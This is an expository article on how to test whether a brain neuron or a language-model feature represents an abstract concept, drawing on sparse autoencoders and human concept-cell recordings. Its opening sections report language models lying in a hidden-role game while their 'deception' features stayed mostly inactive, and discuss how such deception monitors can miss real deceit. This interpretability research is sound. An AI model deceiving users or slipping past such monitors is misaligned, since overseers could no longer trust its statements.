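# When does a neuron or model feature represent an abstract concept? Tests of invariance across images, wording, language and context

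## What it takes for a unit to represent a concept

Neuroscientists and AI researchers both record the activity of small parts of a large system and ask what that activity stands for. The part may be a neuron that fires when a patient sees photographs of one actress, or a component of a language model that becomes active on text about lying. Researchers in both fields often say that the part represents the person or the idea, and this claim can be tested. A part that represents deception should respond to deception in a direct statement, a paraphrase, a translation or an act that isn't labelled as deception. It should respond much less to things that merely resemble deception.

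Suppose a company builds a safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever a language model's internal component labelled "deception" becomes active. If the component actually responds to the English word, the alarm goes off when a user asks for a summary of a fraud trial, but not when the model falsely tells a customer that a faulty product has passed its tests. People and models rarely use the word "deception" while deceiving someone, so the monitor misses the cases it was built to catch.

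*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in an adapted party game where one player gains by hiding a secret role. Every model lied at least once when the other players demanded an answer. In one of Google's Gemma models, components automatically labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive through most of the lies. The only related component that reliably became active was labelled "secrecy in interactions". DeLeeuw and colleagues call the results preliminary, and some models played only two games. The deception components may track talk about deception rather than the act of deceiving, or their labels may be wrong.

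### Units, activations and sparse autoencoders

A unit is one measurable element of a brain or a model. For a biological neuron, the measurement is usually its firing rate in electrical spikes per second, and for a model unit, it is an activation. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and each number is the activation of one artificial neuron. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

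Many artificial neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so single neurons are often a poor place to look for concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows examples of both coherent and polysemantic neurons in a language model, Pythia-6.9B, and an image-text model, OpenCLIP. For neurons with close counterparts in other models, the five inputs that activated each neuron most had a coherent theme, while those for randomly chosen neurons from the same layers were a mix of unrelated things. Five inputs per neuron are too few to measure this difference, so they serve only as an illustration.

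The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a layer with d neurons may encode many more than d concepts by giving each concept its own direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, but in a space with thousands of dimensions a very large number can be nearly perpendicular. Each neuron then lies partly along many directions and takes part in many concepts. This remains a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

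A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. Researchers first collect a large store of activations, h, from one layer of a finished model. They then train a small separate network with two halves. An encoder turns h into a list z that is several times longer, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, weighted by λ. This pushes most entries to zero, so each h is reconstructed as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. Some later designs simply keep the k largest entries. Researchers treat each entry of z, together with its direction, as one unit, called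 a feature.

That objective does not refer to concepts. After training, an automated pipeline labels each feature by gathering the inputs that activate it most strongly and proposing a description of what they share. This label describes only the feature's strongest activations and does not show which instances of the concept the feature misses. Training can also leave 10 to 50 percent of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder rarely or never active, and it may divide one concept among several features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression in the model. By this definition, every feature represents a concept. But they also note that many of the features autoencoders extract may have no causal role, so it is safer to call any such direction a feature and treat the claim that it represents a concept as needing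 evidence.

### Selectivity, tolerance and strict invariance

Let f(c, n) be a unit's response to concept c in form n, where the form is the way someone presents the concept: a photograph, a written name, a spoken name, a paraphrase, a translation. Let c* be the concept in the unit's label. Strict invariance holds when

f(c*, n) = f(c*, n′) for every pair of forms n and n′.

Real responses vary from trial to trial, so the equality applies to their distribution. An observer who saw only the response to c* could not tell which form had produced it. Tolerance asks for less:

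f(c*, n) > f(c, n) for every form n and every other concept c.

A tolerant unit responds more to its concept, c*, than to other concepts in every form, though the strength of its response may vary between forms. Selectivity is the degree to which the unit responds to c* and not to other concepts. One common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random instance of c* drives the unit more strongly than a random other stimulus, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when the unit's response distinguishes the two no better than chance and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

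The invented responses below compare deception with honest error, which can also leave someone believing something false. This makes honest error a near neighbour, a control that resembles the concept without being an instance of it.

| Unit | Deception, English noun | Deception, English description | Deception, French description | Error, English noun | Error, English description | Error, French description | ROC area |
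|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| E | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Unit A is strictly invariant. Unit B is tolerant but not strictly invariant. It responds more to deception than to error in every column, but its response falls from 9 for the English noun to 4 for the French description, so it varies with the form. Unit B's ROC area is perfect, like unit A's, so a perfect ROC area cannot establish strict invariance. Unit C is also tolerant, but it responds less to a French description of a deception (3) than to the English noun for error (4). No single alarm threshold works for unit C, and a monitor would have to know the form before it could interpret the response, so a tolerant unit can still fall short of what an engineer needs.

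Unit D is always on, so it passes the test of strict invariance but carries no information. In the mathematics of image recognition, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, define a representation as invariant if two inputs get the same output whenever one is a transformation of the other, such as a shifted or enlarged copy of a picture. A constant function, like Unit D, satisfies this trivially, so they add the converse requirement that two inputs share an output only if one is a transformation of the other. This requirement applies to a whole representation, whereas a single unit only needs to distinguish one concept from the rest. Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008), in *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception*, give the example of a robot that follows Robert de Niro through a film. It needs invariance to recognize him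 as his appearance changes, and selectivity to avoid mistaking Al Pacino for him.

Units similar to unit D occur in practice, with specific labels. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined a feature from a published autoencoder for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its automatic label concerned intensifying adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale. The feature fired on 47.5 percent of all inputs, and for 232 ambiguous words, among them "foot", "church" and "win", it responded about equally to the different senses. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret the feature as encoding word form. But a unit that is active on almost half of all inputs seems a poor detector of any particular word, and this one is more like unit D.

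Unit E responds to one English word. If an experimenter presented only the nouns, it would score a perfect ROC area, with responses of 9 against 0. Its failure to respond to other forms would appear only if the test included them. Ait Hou and Hwa studied the effect of word form using 407 English words with clearly different senses, such as "bank". They compared sentence pairs that shared the word but differed in its sense with pairs that shared the sense but used different words. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing the word made the neurons' activity more alike than sharing the meaning did. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs sharing the word and 0.076 for pairs sharing the sense. The problem persisted in autoencoders, where 18 to 36 percent of the features active on these words failed to distinguish their senses. The study measured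 activity at the word itself, where the word's identity should be strong, and in GPT-2 the advantage of form over meaning shrank considerably in later layers. Even so, a unit that scores highly on a single form could still be a word detector.

Experimenters need to vary a concept separately from every feature that correlates with it, or they may mistake a response to one of those features for a response to the concept. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) give the example of a brain response that seems to track ripeness in an experiment where the ripe apples are red and the unripe ones green. The response could equally be tracking colour. With apples that stay green when ripe, the experimenter can hold colour fixed and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness. Pohl and colleagues measure a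 response's sensitivity to a target as I(s; r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the target s that the response r removes, and they warn that such figures mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant feature.

### The disjunction problem

No finite list of controls can establish which concept a unit represents. If a unit fires at dogs and also, in poor light, at foxes, we could describe it as representing dogs and sometimes firing in error, or as representing "dog or fox" and never firing in error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, famous in the 1980s. If a state represents whatever causes it, there is no reason to choose "dog" over "dog or fox", and mistakes become impossible.

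The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sorts the unwanted causes into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in a language model:

- Lookalikes, such as the fox. For a deception feature these include honest error and sarcasm.
- Direct interference, such as a drug or an electrode. A researcher who adds activity to a feature by hand does the same.
- Prompts that bring the thing to mind, such as a question about what kind of animal Fido is. A request to define "deception" belongs here.
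- Intermediate steps on the way from the thing to the unit, such as the dog's image on the retina. In a model these are the tokens.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober treat the intermediate steps as a separate difficulty, the distality problem, and hold that a theory of content has to solve both this and the disjunction problem.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept in autoencoders as a set of inputs. A unit detects a concept if it is active on every member of the set, and separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else. A unit active on all tigers and all cars, and nothing else, detects "tiger" but separates only "tiger or car". People call such a unit polysemantic because they have no single word for that set. Unit D, which is always on, detects every concept under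 this definition. Separation also depends on which inputs were studied, because the unit may be active on other inputs that nobody sampled.

Philosophers have mostly tried to settle whether a neuron represents "dog" or "dog or fox" by adding a further condition to causation, but no solution is generally accepted. One proposal appeals to the neuron's function. If a neuron makes rabbits freeze when a dog is near, and rabbits with that neuron survived because of it, then its function is to detect dogs, and firing at a fox is an error. Critics answer that sensitivity to anything that looks like a dog would have served the rabbits equally well. Another version bases the function on learning, but Fodor objected that a fox shown during training would have triggered the same response, so the training also fits "dog or fox". He instead proposed asymmetric dependence, in which foxes trigger the state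 only because dogs do, so removing the link from dogs would remove the link from foxes, but not the reverse. However, an electrode can trigger the state whether or not dogs do.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the functional answer to AI. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, they argue that internal states can acquire content through learning and stable use, without an evolutionary history, and that content depends partly on what later parts of the system do with a state. This raises a problem for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few active features, regardless of what the model does with those features. The original model also runs without the autoencoder, so a "deception" feature has a function only if the model's own later layers respond to the same direction. Researchers can find out whether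 they do only by changing the feature's activity and measuring the output.

How much this matters depends on how strong the claim is. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses of representation: information, usable information and information that is actually used. In the weakest sense, any internal state that varies with the input counts as a representation, much as a heart rate represents excitement. Such a state cannot misrepresent anything and has no single definite content. A correlation between a feature and its label supports a claim of this weak kind. The designers of the monitor in the opening example need a stronger claim, because they want to say that the feature was wrong when it did not activate.

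An experimenter can make progress without settling the philosophy by testing "this unit represents deception" against specific alternatives, each of which differs from deception in some cases. One plausible alternative is that the unit represents secrecy. The one feature that responded reliably in the party game was labeled as secrecy, and *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of ten linked deception features in which the two that stood out were labeled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". But a doctor keeps secrets without lying. A player with a hidden role has a secret whether it lies or openly declines to answer, so comparing those two replies, with the role held fixed, would distinguish secrecy from deception.

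### Abstract representations and abstract concepts

"Abstract" can describe how a unit responds or what it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal activity that encodes something, from its content, the thing encoded. Ison and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron in a human hippocampus whose firing rose from 0.03 to 16 spikes per second in response to different pictures of Jennifer Aniston and which was almost silent for 80 other pictures. They take such neurons, now known as concept cells, as evidence of an abstract representation of a person's identity, although the person is concrete. Deception and justice are abstract in content, but a unit could respond to them only in a narrow context, such as English legal prose.

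Abstract content is harder to test, mainly because the experimenter lacks a set of correct labels. It is clear whether a photograph shows Aniston, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that in existing test environments it is not always clear whether a model's behaviour counts as strategic deception. Definitions of deception also differ. DeLeeuw and colleagues cite one that requires intentionally communicating a belief one does not hold, while their own working definition lists failure to acknowledge uncertainty as a mark of deception. A sincere but overconfident answer has that mark but does not meet the intention-based definition. If a unit does not activate on such an answer, that may count as a miss under the working definition and a success under the intention-based one.

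The forms of an abstract concept also vary less predictably than pictures of an object. Shifting or enlarging a picture is a known operation that leaves the object unchanged, but no such operation turns a forged cheque into a feint in football, though both deceive. They share a relation between what one party knows and what it leads another to believe, and almost any change of form also changes the topic. DeLeeuw and colleagues met this difficulty in a second experiment, on insider trading. Some features separated responses that carried out a trade from refusals, which they interpreted as a sign of ethical decision-making. But the most discriminating features had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". Replies that execute a trade are full of trading details and refusals need not be, so the features may have tracked the trade rather than the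 wrongdoing.

An abstract concept may also have no single unit that represents it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares two kinds of deception classifiers for Gemma-2-27B, one using many autoencoder features at once and the other using the model's raw activations. The two performed about equally well, with the raw activations giving slightly better results. A model can therefore carry usable information about deception across many features, even if any one feature labeled as deception misses most cases. Tests of a single unit are most reliable for particular people and places, where people agree on which stimuli count.

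## Human neurons tested with pictures, written names and spoken names

Researchers can record single neurons in awake people only when patients already need brain electrodes for medical reasons. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons can help some of them by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. When scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, surgeons implant thin probes and monitor the patient for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how microwires 40 micrometres wide stick out of the tip of each probe and pick up spikes from nearby neurons. Doctors choose the sites on clinical grounds alone, and often choose the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and that people need for remembering facts and events. Patients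 can look at pictures on a laptop while they wait for seizures.

One wire usually picks up several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by their shape. Researchers call a group of spikes a single unit if they all seem to come from one neuron, and a multi-unit if the software cannot separate the neurons. Rey and colleagues describe a 16-minute recording in which one wire picked up 17,439 spikes. About 1 percent came from a neuron that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and its response could not be seen until the software had sorted the spikes. Multi-units complicate claims about invariance. If one neuron responds to a woman's face and its neighbour responds to her written name, a multi-unit that includes both will look like a single neuron that responds to the face and the name. This should be rare, because neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things.

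### Several pictures of the same person

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients over 21 sessions. The researchers began with a screening session in which the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, in random order. To keep the patient's attention, the researchers asked them to press a key after each picture to report whether it contained a human face.

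The researchers then quickly worked out which pictures had driven at least one unit. They held a separate testing session as soon as possible, so that the wires would still be recording the same neurons, and showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures. They made the views as different as they could in clothing, size and viewpoint, and mixed in single pictures of other things. An average testing session had 89 pictures, including several views each of 14 people or things.

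Screening was necessary because a typical responsive unit responded to only about 3 percent of the pictures, so a random choice would usually have missed its preferred one. The testing session tested invariance. A unit that had responded in the morning to a smile or a red dress in one photograph should not respond to other photographs of the same woman without them.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted each unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over the picture's six presentations. They considered the unit to have responded if this median was at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's average baseline count by more than five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture in the testing sessions.

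### The ROC area and the random groups

A response to one picture says nothing about the other views, so the researchers next calculated an ROC area for each responsive unit. Suppose a unit fires a median of 6, 4 and 1 spikes for three pictures of an actress, and 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 spikes for five other pictures. An experimenter can start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step:

| Spikes needed to count as a response | Pictures of the actress that pass | Other pictures that pass |
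|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| 0 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The ROC curve plots the share of actress pictures that pass against the share of other pictures that pass. The area under it can also be found by comparing each actress picture with each of the five other pictures, which makes 15 pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the actress picture has more spikes, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 if it has fewer. The actress pictures with 6 and 4 spikes have more than all five others, so they score 5 each. The one with 1 spike has more than the three zeros, ties with the other 1 and has fewer than the 2, so it scores 3.5. The area is (5 + 5 + 3.5) / 15 = 0.90.

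With few pictures, an area this high can easily arise by chance. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore drew 99 random groups of pictures for each unit, each the same size as the real set, and calculated each group's area as if its pictures all showed one person. They called a unit invariant only if the real area was larger than all 99. The invented unit would almost certainly fail this test. Eight pictures can form 56 groups of three, and three of those groups have an area of 0.90 or more, so 99 random draws would nearly always include one of them. With almost 90 pictures, such coincidences are much rarer.

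Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed. Thirty-eight of these preferred a particular person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a type of food. The 51 units had ROC areas from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. The count hardly changed when the researchers used single presentations instead of medians (55 units) or when they used a standard analysis of variance (49 units). Twenty-one of the 51 were multi-units.

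The test is looser than the word "invariant" suggests, because a unit can pass by preferring an individual or object on average, without responding to every view. Suppose a unit responds equally to two of seven pictures of an actress and is silent for the other five and for 80 pictures of other things. Its ROC area is only 0.64, yet this would exceed the areas for all 99 random groups of pictures more than half the time, because few random groups would contain both of the pictures it responds to. The lowest area reported for the 51 units was higher, at 0.76, but an otherwise silent unit could reach that by responding to only about half the pictures of the individual or object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledged this looseness, saying that by invariance they meant that different pictures of one individual or object activate the unit "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely". This is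 closer to tolerance than to strict invariance, and a unit that does not respond to some views falls short even of tolerance.

The ROC area also depends on which pictures the experimenter counts as instances of the concept. The Jennifer Aniston neuron had a perfect area of 1.00 for seven pictures of her alone, but it did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. The analysis placed those among the "other" pictures, so the lack of response counted as correct; if they had been classed as pictures of Aniston, it would have counted as a set of misses. For another unit, the researchers treated pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple as one landmark because the patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera House. This choice is easier to defend, because Rey and colleagues' review describes experiments with very brief presentations in which such neurons fired only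 when the patient recognized the picture. What the patient takes a picture to show may therefore matter more than what it does show. Still, two buildings that a patient confuses presumably look alike, and the unit may have responded to their shape.

### Adding written and spoken names

A written name does not look like a face, so it is a better test of abstraction than another photograph. The clearest example in 2005 was a unit in one patient's hippocampus that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that didn't show her. Those pictures were a good close comparison because they showed a different person in the same costume.

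Only eight of the 132 responsive units (6 percent) responded to a person or thing and to its written name but to no other name. The true share may be a little higher, because the researchers showed names in only 18 of the 21 sessions. Even so, most of the evidence for invariance in 2005 came from pictures alone.

*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), by Quian Quiroga, Kraskov, Koch and Fried, added spoken names. The patients saw three pictures of each person or object, read the name on a screen and heard a computer voice pronounce it. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* reports a sample of more than 750 neurons in seven patients. According to Cohanpour and Hopkins's 2013 lecture slides, which share the paper's title, 79 units responded to at least one stimulus.

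Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes the paper's account of two of the neurons. One, in the hippocampus, responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The other, in the entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main source of input from the rest of the cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the experiment.

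Five units responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two before. For a neuron to respond to both a person's face and their name, the patient must have learned the link, because nothing in the shape of a face predicts the name. These units suggest that such learning can be quick.

The 2009 study also compared four parts of the medial temporal lobe. Information from the visual areas passes through the parahippocampal cortex and the entorhinal cortex before it reaches the hippocampus, and responses that held across pictures and names became more common along this route. According to Cohanpour and Hopkins, the hippocampus ranked highest of the four areas on every measure: invariance across pictures, responses to written names, responses to spoken names, and all of these together. The 2005 results for names fit this pattern, since six of the eight units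 that responded to a name were in the hippocampus.

### Can the response reveal which picture the patient saw?

Neither study could establish strict invariance. A neuron can have a perfect ROC area and still respond more strongly to some pictures of a person than to others, and six presentations of each picture are too few to measure such differences reliably. Rey, Gori and colleagues therefore presented each stimulus 30 times in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020).

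The researchers recorded only from the hippocampus and amygdala of six patients in Buenos Aires. After a screening session, they chose three to five pictures that had made a unit respond and prepared five stimuli for each person or thing pictured: the original picture, two new ones, the written name and the name in a synthetic voice. Of 450 units, 35 responded. Some responded to more than one person, so the analysis covered 47 "identities", meaning pairings of a unit with a person or thing it responded to.

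For each identity, Rey and colleagues first compared the unit's spike counts for the three pictures with its counts for three randomly chosen pictures of other people or things, repeating the comparison 1,000 times with new random choices. For 36 of the 47 identities, the unit responded clearly more strongly to that identity's pictures. They call this visual invariance, though they note that the responses to the three pictures may still differ. Responses to names were less common. The unit responded to the written name for 38 percent of identities and to the spoken name for 45 percent. It showed visual invariance and responded to both names for only 28 percent.

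They then tested whether a unit's spike counts could be used to tell the pictures apart. A statistical program, called a decoder, learned from all but one of the presentations how many spikes each picture tended to produce, then guessed which picture had produced the remaining count. For a unit that responded to three pictures of the television personality Charlotte Caniggia, the decoder was right 30 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. It did better than chance for only 7 of the 35 units. Noise in the spike counts doesn't fully explain this result, because a decoder could distinguish a person who activated the unit from one who did not for 33 of the 35 units, even though it had learned from one stimulus of each kind and was tested on different ones.

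The result for the other 28 units is good evidence that differences between pictures were small, but it does not prove that there were none. One unit, which responded to the actor Jackie Chan, averaged 14.2 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 5.7. If that figure describes the variation from one presentation to the next, a comparison of two pictures with 30 presentations each would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 spikes per second. It would often miss a difference between 14 spikes per second for one photograph and 12 for another, which an engineer could ignore but which would still violate strict invariance.

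Similar responses to two pictures also do not show that a neuron represents them as the same person. Rey and colleagues compared their data with recordings from *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018), in which single neurons responded to several different, mostly associated, people or things. When one neuron responded to two pictures, the strength of the response differed in 14 percent of pairs showing different people or things and 20 percent of pairs showing the same person, a difference small enough to be chance. These neurons seem to respond either at about full strength or hardly at all, so almost any two stimuli that activate a neuron will produce similar responses. Latency, the delay before the response begins, was slightly more informative. It differed in 19 percent of the pairs from different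 identities and 9 percent of those from the same identity.

### Why names differ from pictures

Rey and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for names, taking only the cases where the picture and the name had both driven the unit:

| Stimuli compared | Pairs with different strength | Pairs with different latency |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the person | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
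| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

These percentages leave out every name that produced no response, so they understate how much the form of the stimulus matters. For most identities, the unit responded to the pictures but not to the written name. When it did respond to a name, it usually did so later than to a picture.

Rey and colleagues think the likely reason is that pictures and names reach the medial temporal lobe from very different parts of the cortex. Different cortical areas specialize in objects and faces, in the shapes of written words and in voices. On their account, a group of neurons called a cell assembly represents each person. The form of the stimulus determines which part of the assembly becomes active first, and those neurons then activate others. They estimate that two pictures of one person activate assemblies that overlap by about 80 percent, while a picture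 and a written name overlap by about 40 percent. Pictures of two closely associated people, such as Bill and Hillary Clinton, overlap by about 4 percent. The experimenters inferred these overlaps from how often a unit that responded to one stimulus also responded to another, because they did not observe whole assemblies.

Some of the delay has simpler causes. A spoken name takes time to pronounce, and a listener usually cannot identify the person from the first sound. This would delay the response to speech even if the cortical routes were equally fast, but it would not explain the delay for written names. A patient who reads a name may also picture the face. Rey and colleagues' 2014 review describes neurons that responded when patients imagined a picture that had previously activated those neurons, so a name could activate a neuron indirectly, through a mental image. The neuron would still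 be responding to the right person, but this would be weaker evidence that it responds to the name itself.

### What researchers count as a concept cell

The term "concept cell" came into use after these discoveries, and its definition is looser than any of the tests. The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) describes the cells as responding "selectively and invariantly to meaningful stimuli" such as specific people, places or objects. Experimenters still have to decide which forms of a stimulus to use and what counts as a response.

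In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) called a neuron a "concept cell" only if it responded to one picture and to its written name. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients to find out whether neurons that had responded to items in a story became active again during sleep. After a morning screening, they tested up to twelve of the pictures that had produced responses, together with the written name of each. Of the 339 units that responded to at least one picture, the researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one and called the remaining 314 "selective neurons". Eighty-six units met the definition of a concept cell.

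This rule is stricter than the 2005 test in some ways and more lenient in others. A neuron that responded to seven photographs of an actress but not to her name would pass the 2005 test but would not count as a concept cell under the 2026 rule. The 2026 rule also excludes neurons that respond to two people, as some of the 51 invariant units of 2005 did. But Niediek and colleagues used only one picture of each person or thing, so a neuron could qualify without being tested on a second one. This is a lower standard than the one in their introduction, which describes concept cells as responding to different pictures and to written and spoken names.

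The share of responsive units that meet a definition depends heavily on the experiment. It was 6 percent (8 of 132) in the 2005 study and 27 percent (86 of 314) in the 2026 study. The later figure excludes units that responded to more than one picture. The later study also presented each stimulus 20 times per short test instead of six, which makes a weak response to a name easier to detect. Its figure may still be slightly too low, because four of the sessions did not include names.

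The choice of forms also changes which part of the brain appears to have the most invariant neurons:

| Region | Invariant across pictures, Quian Quiroga and colleagues | Responded to the written name, Quian Quiroga and colleagues | One picture and its written name, Niediek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 27 of 60 (45%) | 6 of 60 | 31 of 98 (32%) |
| Parahippocampal region | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0 of 20 | 15 of 123 (12%) |
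| Amygdala | 8 of 30 (27%) | 1 of 30 | 40 of 93 (43%) |
| Entorhinal cortex | 5 of 22 (23%) | 1 of 22 | not analysed |

The parahippocampal region had the highest share of invariant units in 2005 when tested with pictures alone, but the lowest share in both studies when tested with written names. Many of its neurons may respond to what a place or object looks like across several views, but not to its name. Tests that use only photographs cannot distinguish these neurons from ones that respond to the person or place in any form.

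The evidence on the amygdala is less consistent. Rey and colleagues found in 2020 that responses to all three forms (pictures, written names and spoken names) were significantly more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala. Niediek and colleagues found a larger share of concept cells in the amygdala than in the hippocampus, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The two studies used different forms of stimulus and different criteria, and 35 responsive units are too few to rank the two regions with much confidence.

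### The forms these experiments left out

Together, the recordings make it very unlikely that these neurons respond only to simple visual features. No arrangement of colours and edges is common to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name, but absent from nearly a hundred other stimuli. For most of the neurons tested in the 2020 study, researchers could not tell from the strength of the response which picture of the person the patient saw. The evidence supports tolerance to names in a minority of neurons, and strict invariance across pictures and names in even fewer.

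Other explanations remain, because some properties of a person stay the same whether the patient sees a picture or reads or hears the name. Rey and colleagues report in their review that neurons were most likely to respond to relatives and the researchers themselves, then to celebrities, then to strangers. A neuron that responded to the person the patient liked most, or had thought about most that week, would respond to that person's photographs, written name and spoken name alike. To rule this out, an experimenter would need control pictures of people who matter just as much to the patient. It is also unknown how many other people or things would activate the same neuron, since each patient saw only about a hundred pictures.

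The verbal tests referred to people only by name, never by a description such as "the actress who played Rachel in *Friends*". A neuron could pass all of them by responding to a face and one learned label for it, but to no other wording for the same person. The spoken names came from a synthetic voice, so the tests never used the person's own voice, which identifies a speaker whatever the words are. They also did not compare a name with someone else's similar-looking or similar-sounding name, as a picture test can do by showing another woman in the Catwoman costume. Each name was presented alone, whereas names in ordinary speech come in sentences, often in the middle of a story and sometimes in another language.

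## What a small set of test stimuli leaves open

An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, but researchers have time to show a patient only about a hundred pictures in a recording session. A neuron that responds only to Jennifer Aniston during the session may also respond to dozens of people and things that the patient wasn't shown. Researchers can't test every object, but they can use the pattern of responses across many neurons to estimate how many objects a neuron responds to.

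### How many things one neuron responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made this estimate from 1,425 units in 11 patients. They define a neuron's sparseness, a, as the fraction of the things a person knows that the neuron responds to. If the person knows U things, a neuron that responds to only one of them has a = 1/U.

Suppose experimenters show S stimuli and a neuron responds to r of them. Waydo and colleagues start by treating every value of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability density of a after the experiment:

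p(a | r) = (S + 1) · C(S, r) · a^r · (1 − a)^(S − r)

Here C(S, r) is the number of ways to choose r stimuli from S. For a neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures, the density is highest at a = 0.01, but values several times smaller are also plausible, so data from a single neuron provide little information about a. The researchers therefore extended the calculation to all the units in a session, including those that responded to none of the pictures, and averaged the results over 34 sessions.

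With the 2005 study's threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, the average distribution peaked at 0.23 percent, with a mean of 0.54 percent. A looser threshold of three standard deviations gave a peak of 0.70 percent and a mean of 1.2 percent. Waydo and colleagues conclude that sparseness most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. At 0.54 percent, a neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of the objects a person recognizes, and about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe would respond to a typical object.

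Now take a neuron with a sparseness of 0.54 percent that has just responded to a picture of Aniston. The experimenters show 87 more items, none of them related to her. The chance that the neuron stays silent for all 87 is

(1 − 0.0054)^87 ≈ 0.62

So in 62 percent of such sessions, a neuron that responds to 50 or more things would appear to respond to only one person. The experimenters would need about 550 unrelated items to bring this chance below 5 percent. To show that a neuron responds to no more than one thing in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 items. At the usual pace of 100 pictures in half an hour, that would take 150 hours, and the wire might stop picking up the neuron's signal long before then.

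The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Patients mostly saw familiar people and places, which activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones, and the wires miss neurons that never fire during a session. Both would make the estimate of sparseness too high. But some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognizing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of these units, the mean rose from 0.54 to 0.9 percent. They also consider whether the neurons signal how recent or familiar a stimulus is. A neuron might then respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things that the patient is currently keeping track of.

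The calculation also assumes that all neurons have the same sparseness, and the data fit this assumption less well than the researchers suggest. At a sparseness of 0.54 percent, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units that together responded to 17.9 of the stimuli. The real sessions averaged 7.9 responsive units and 16.4 stimuli, so each unit must have responded to about two stimuli on average, compared with a predicted 1.3.

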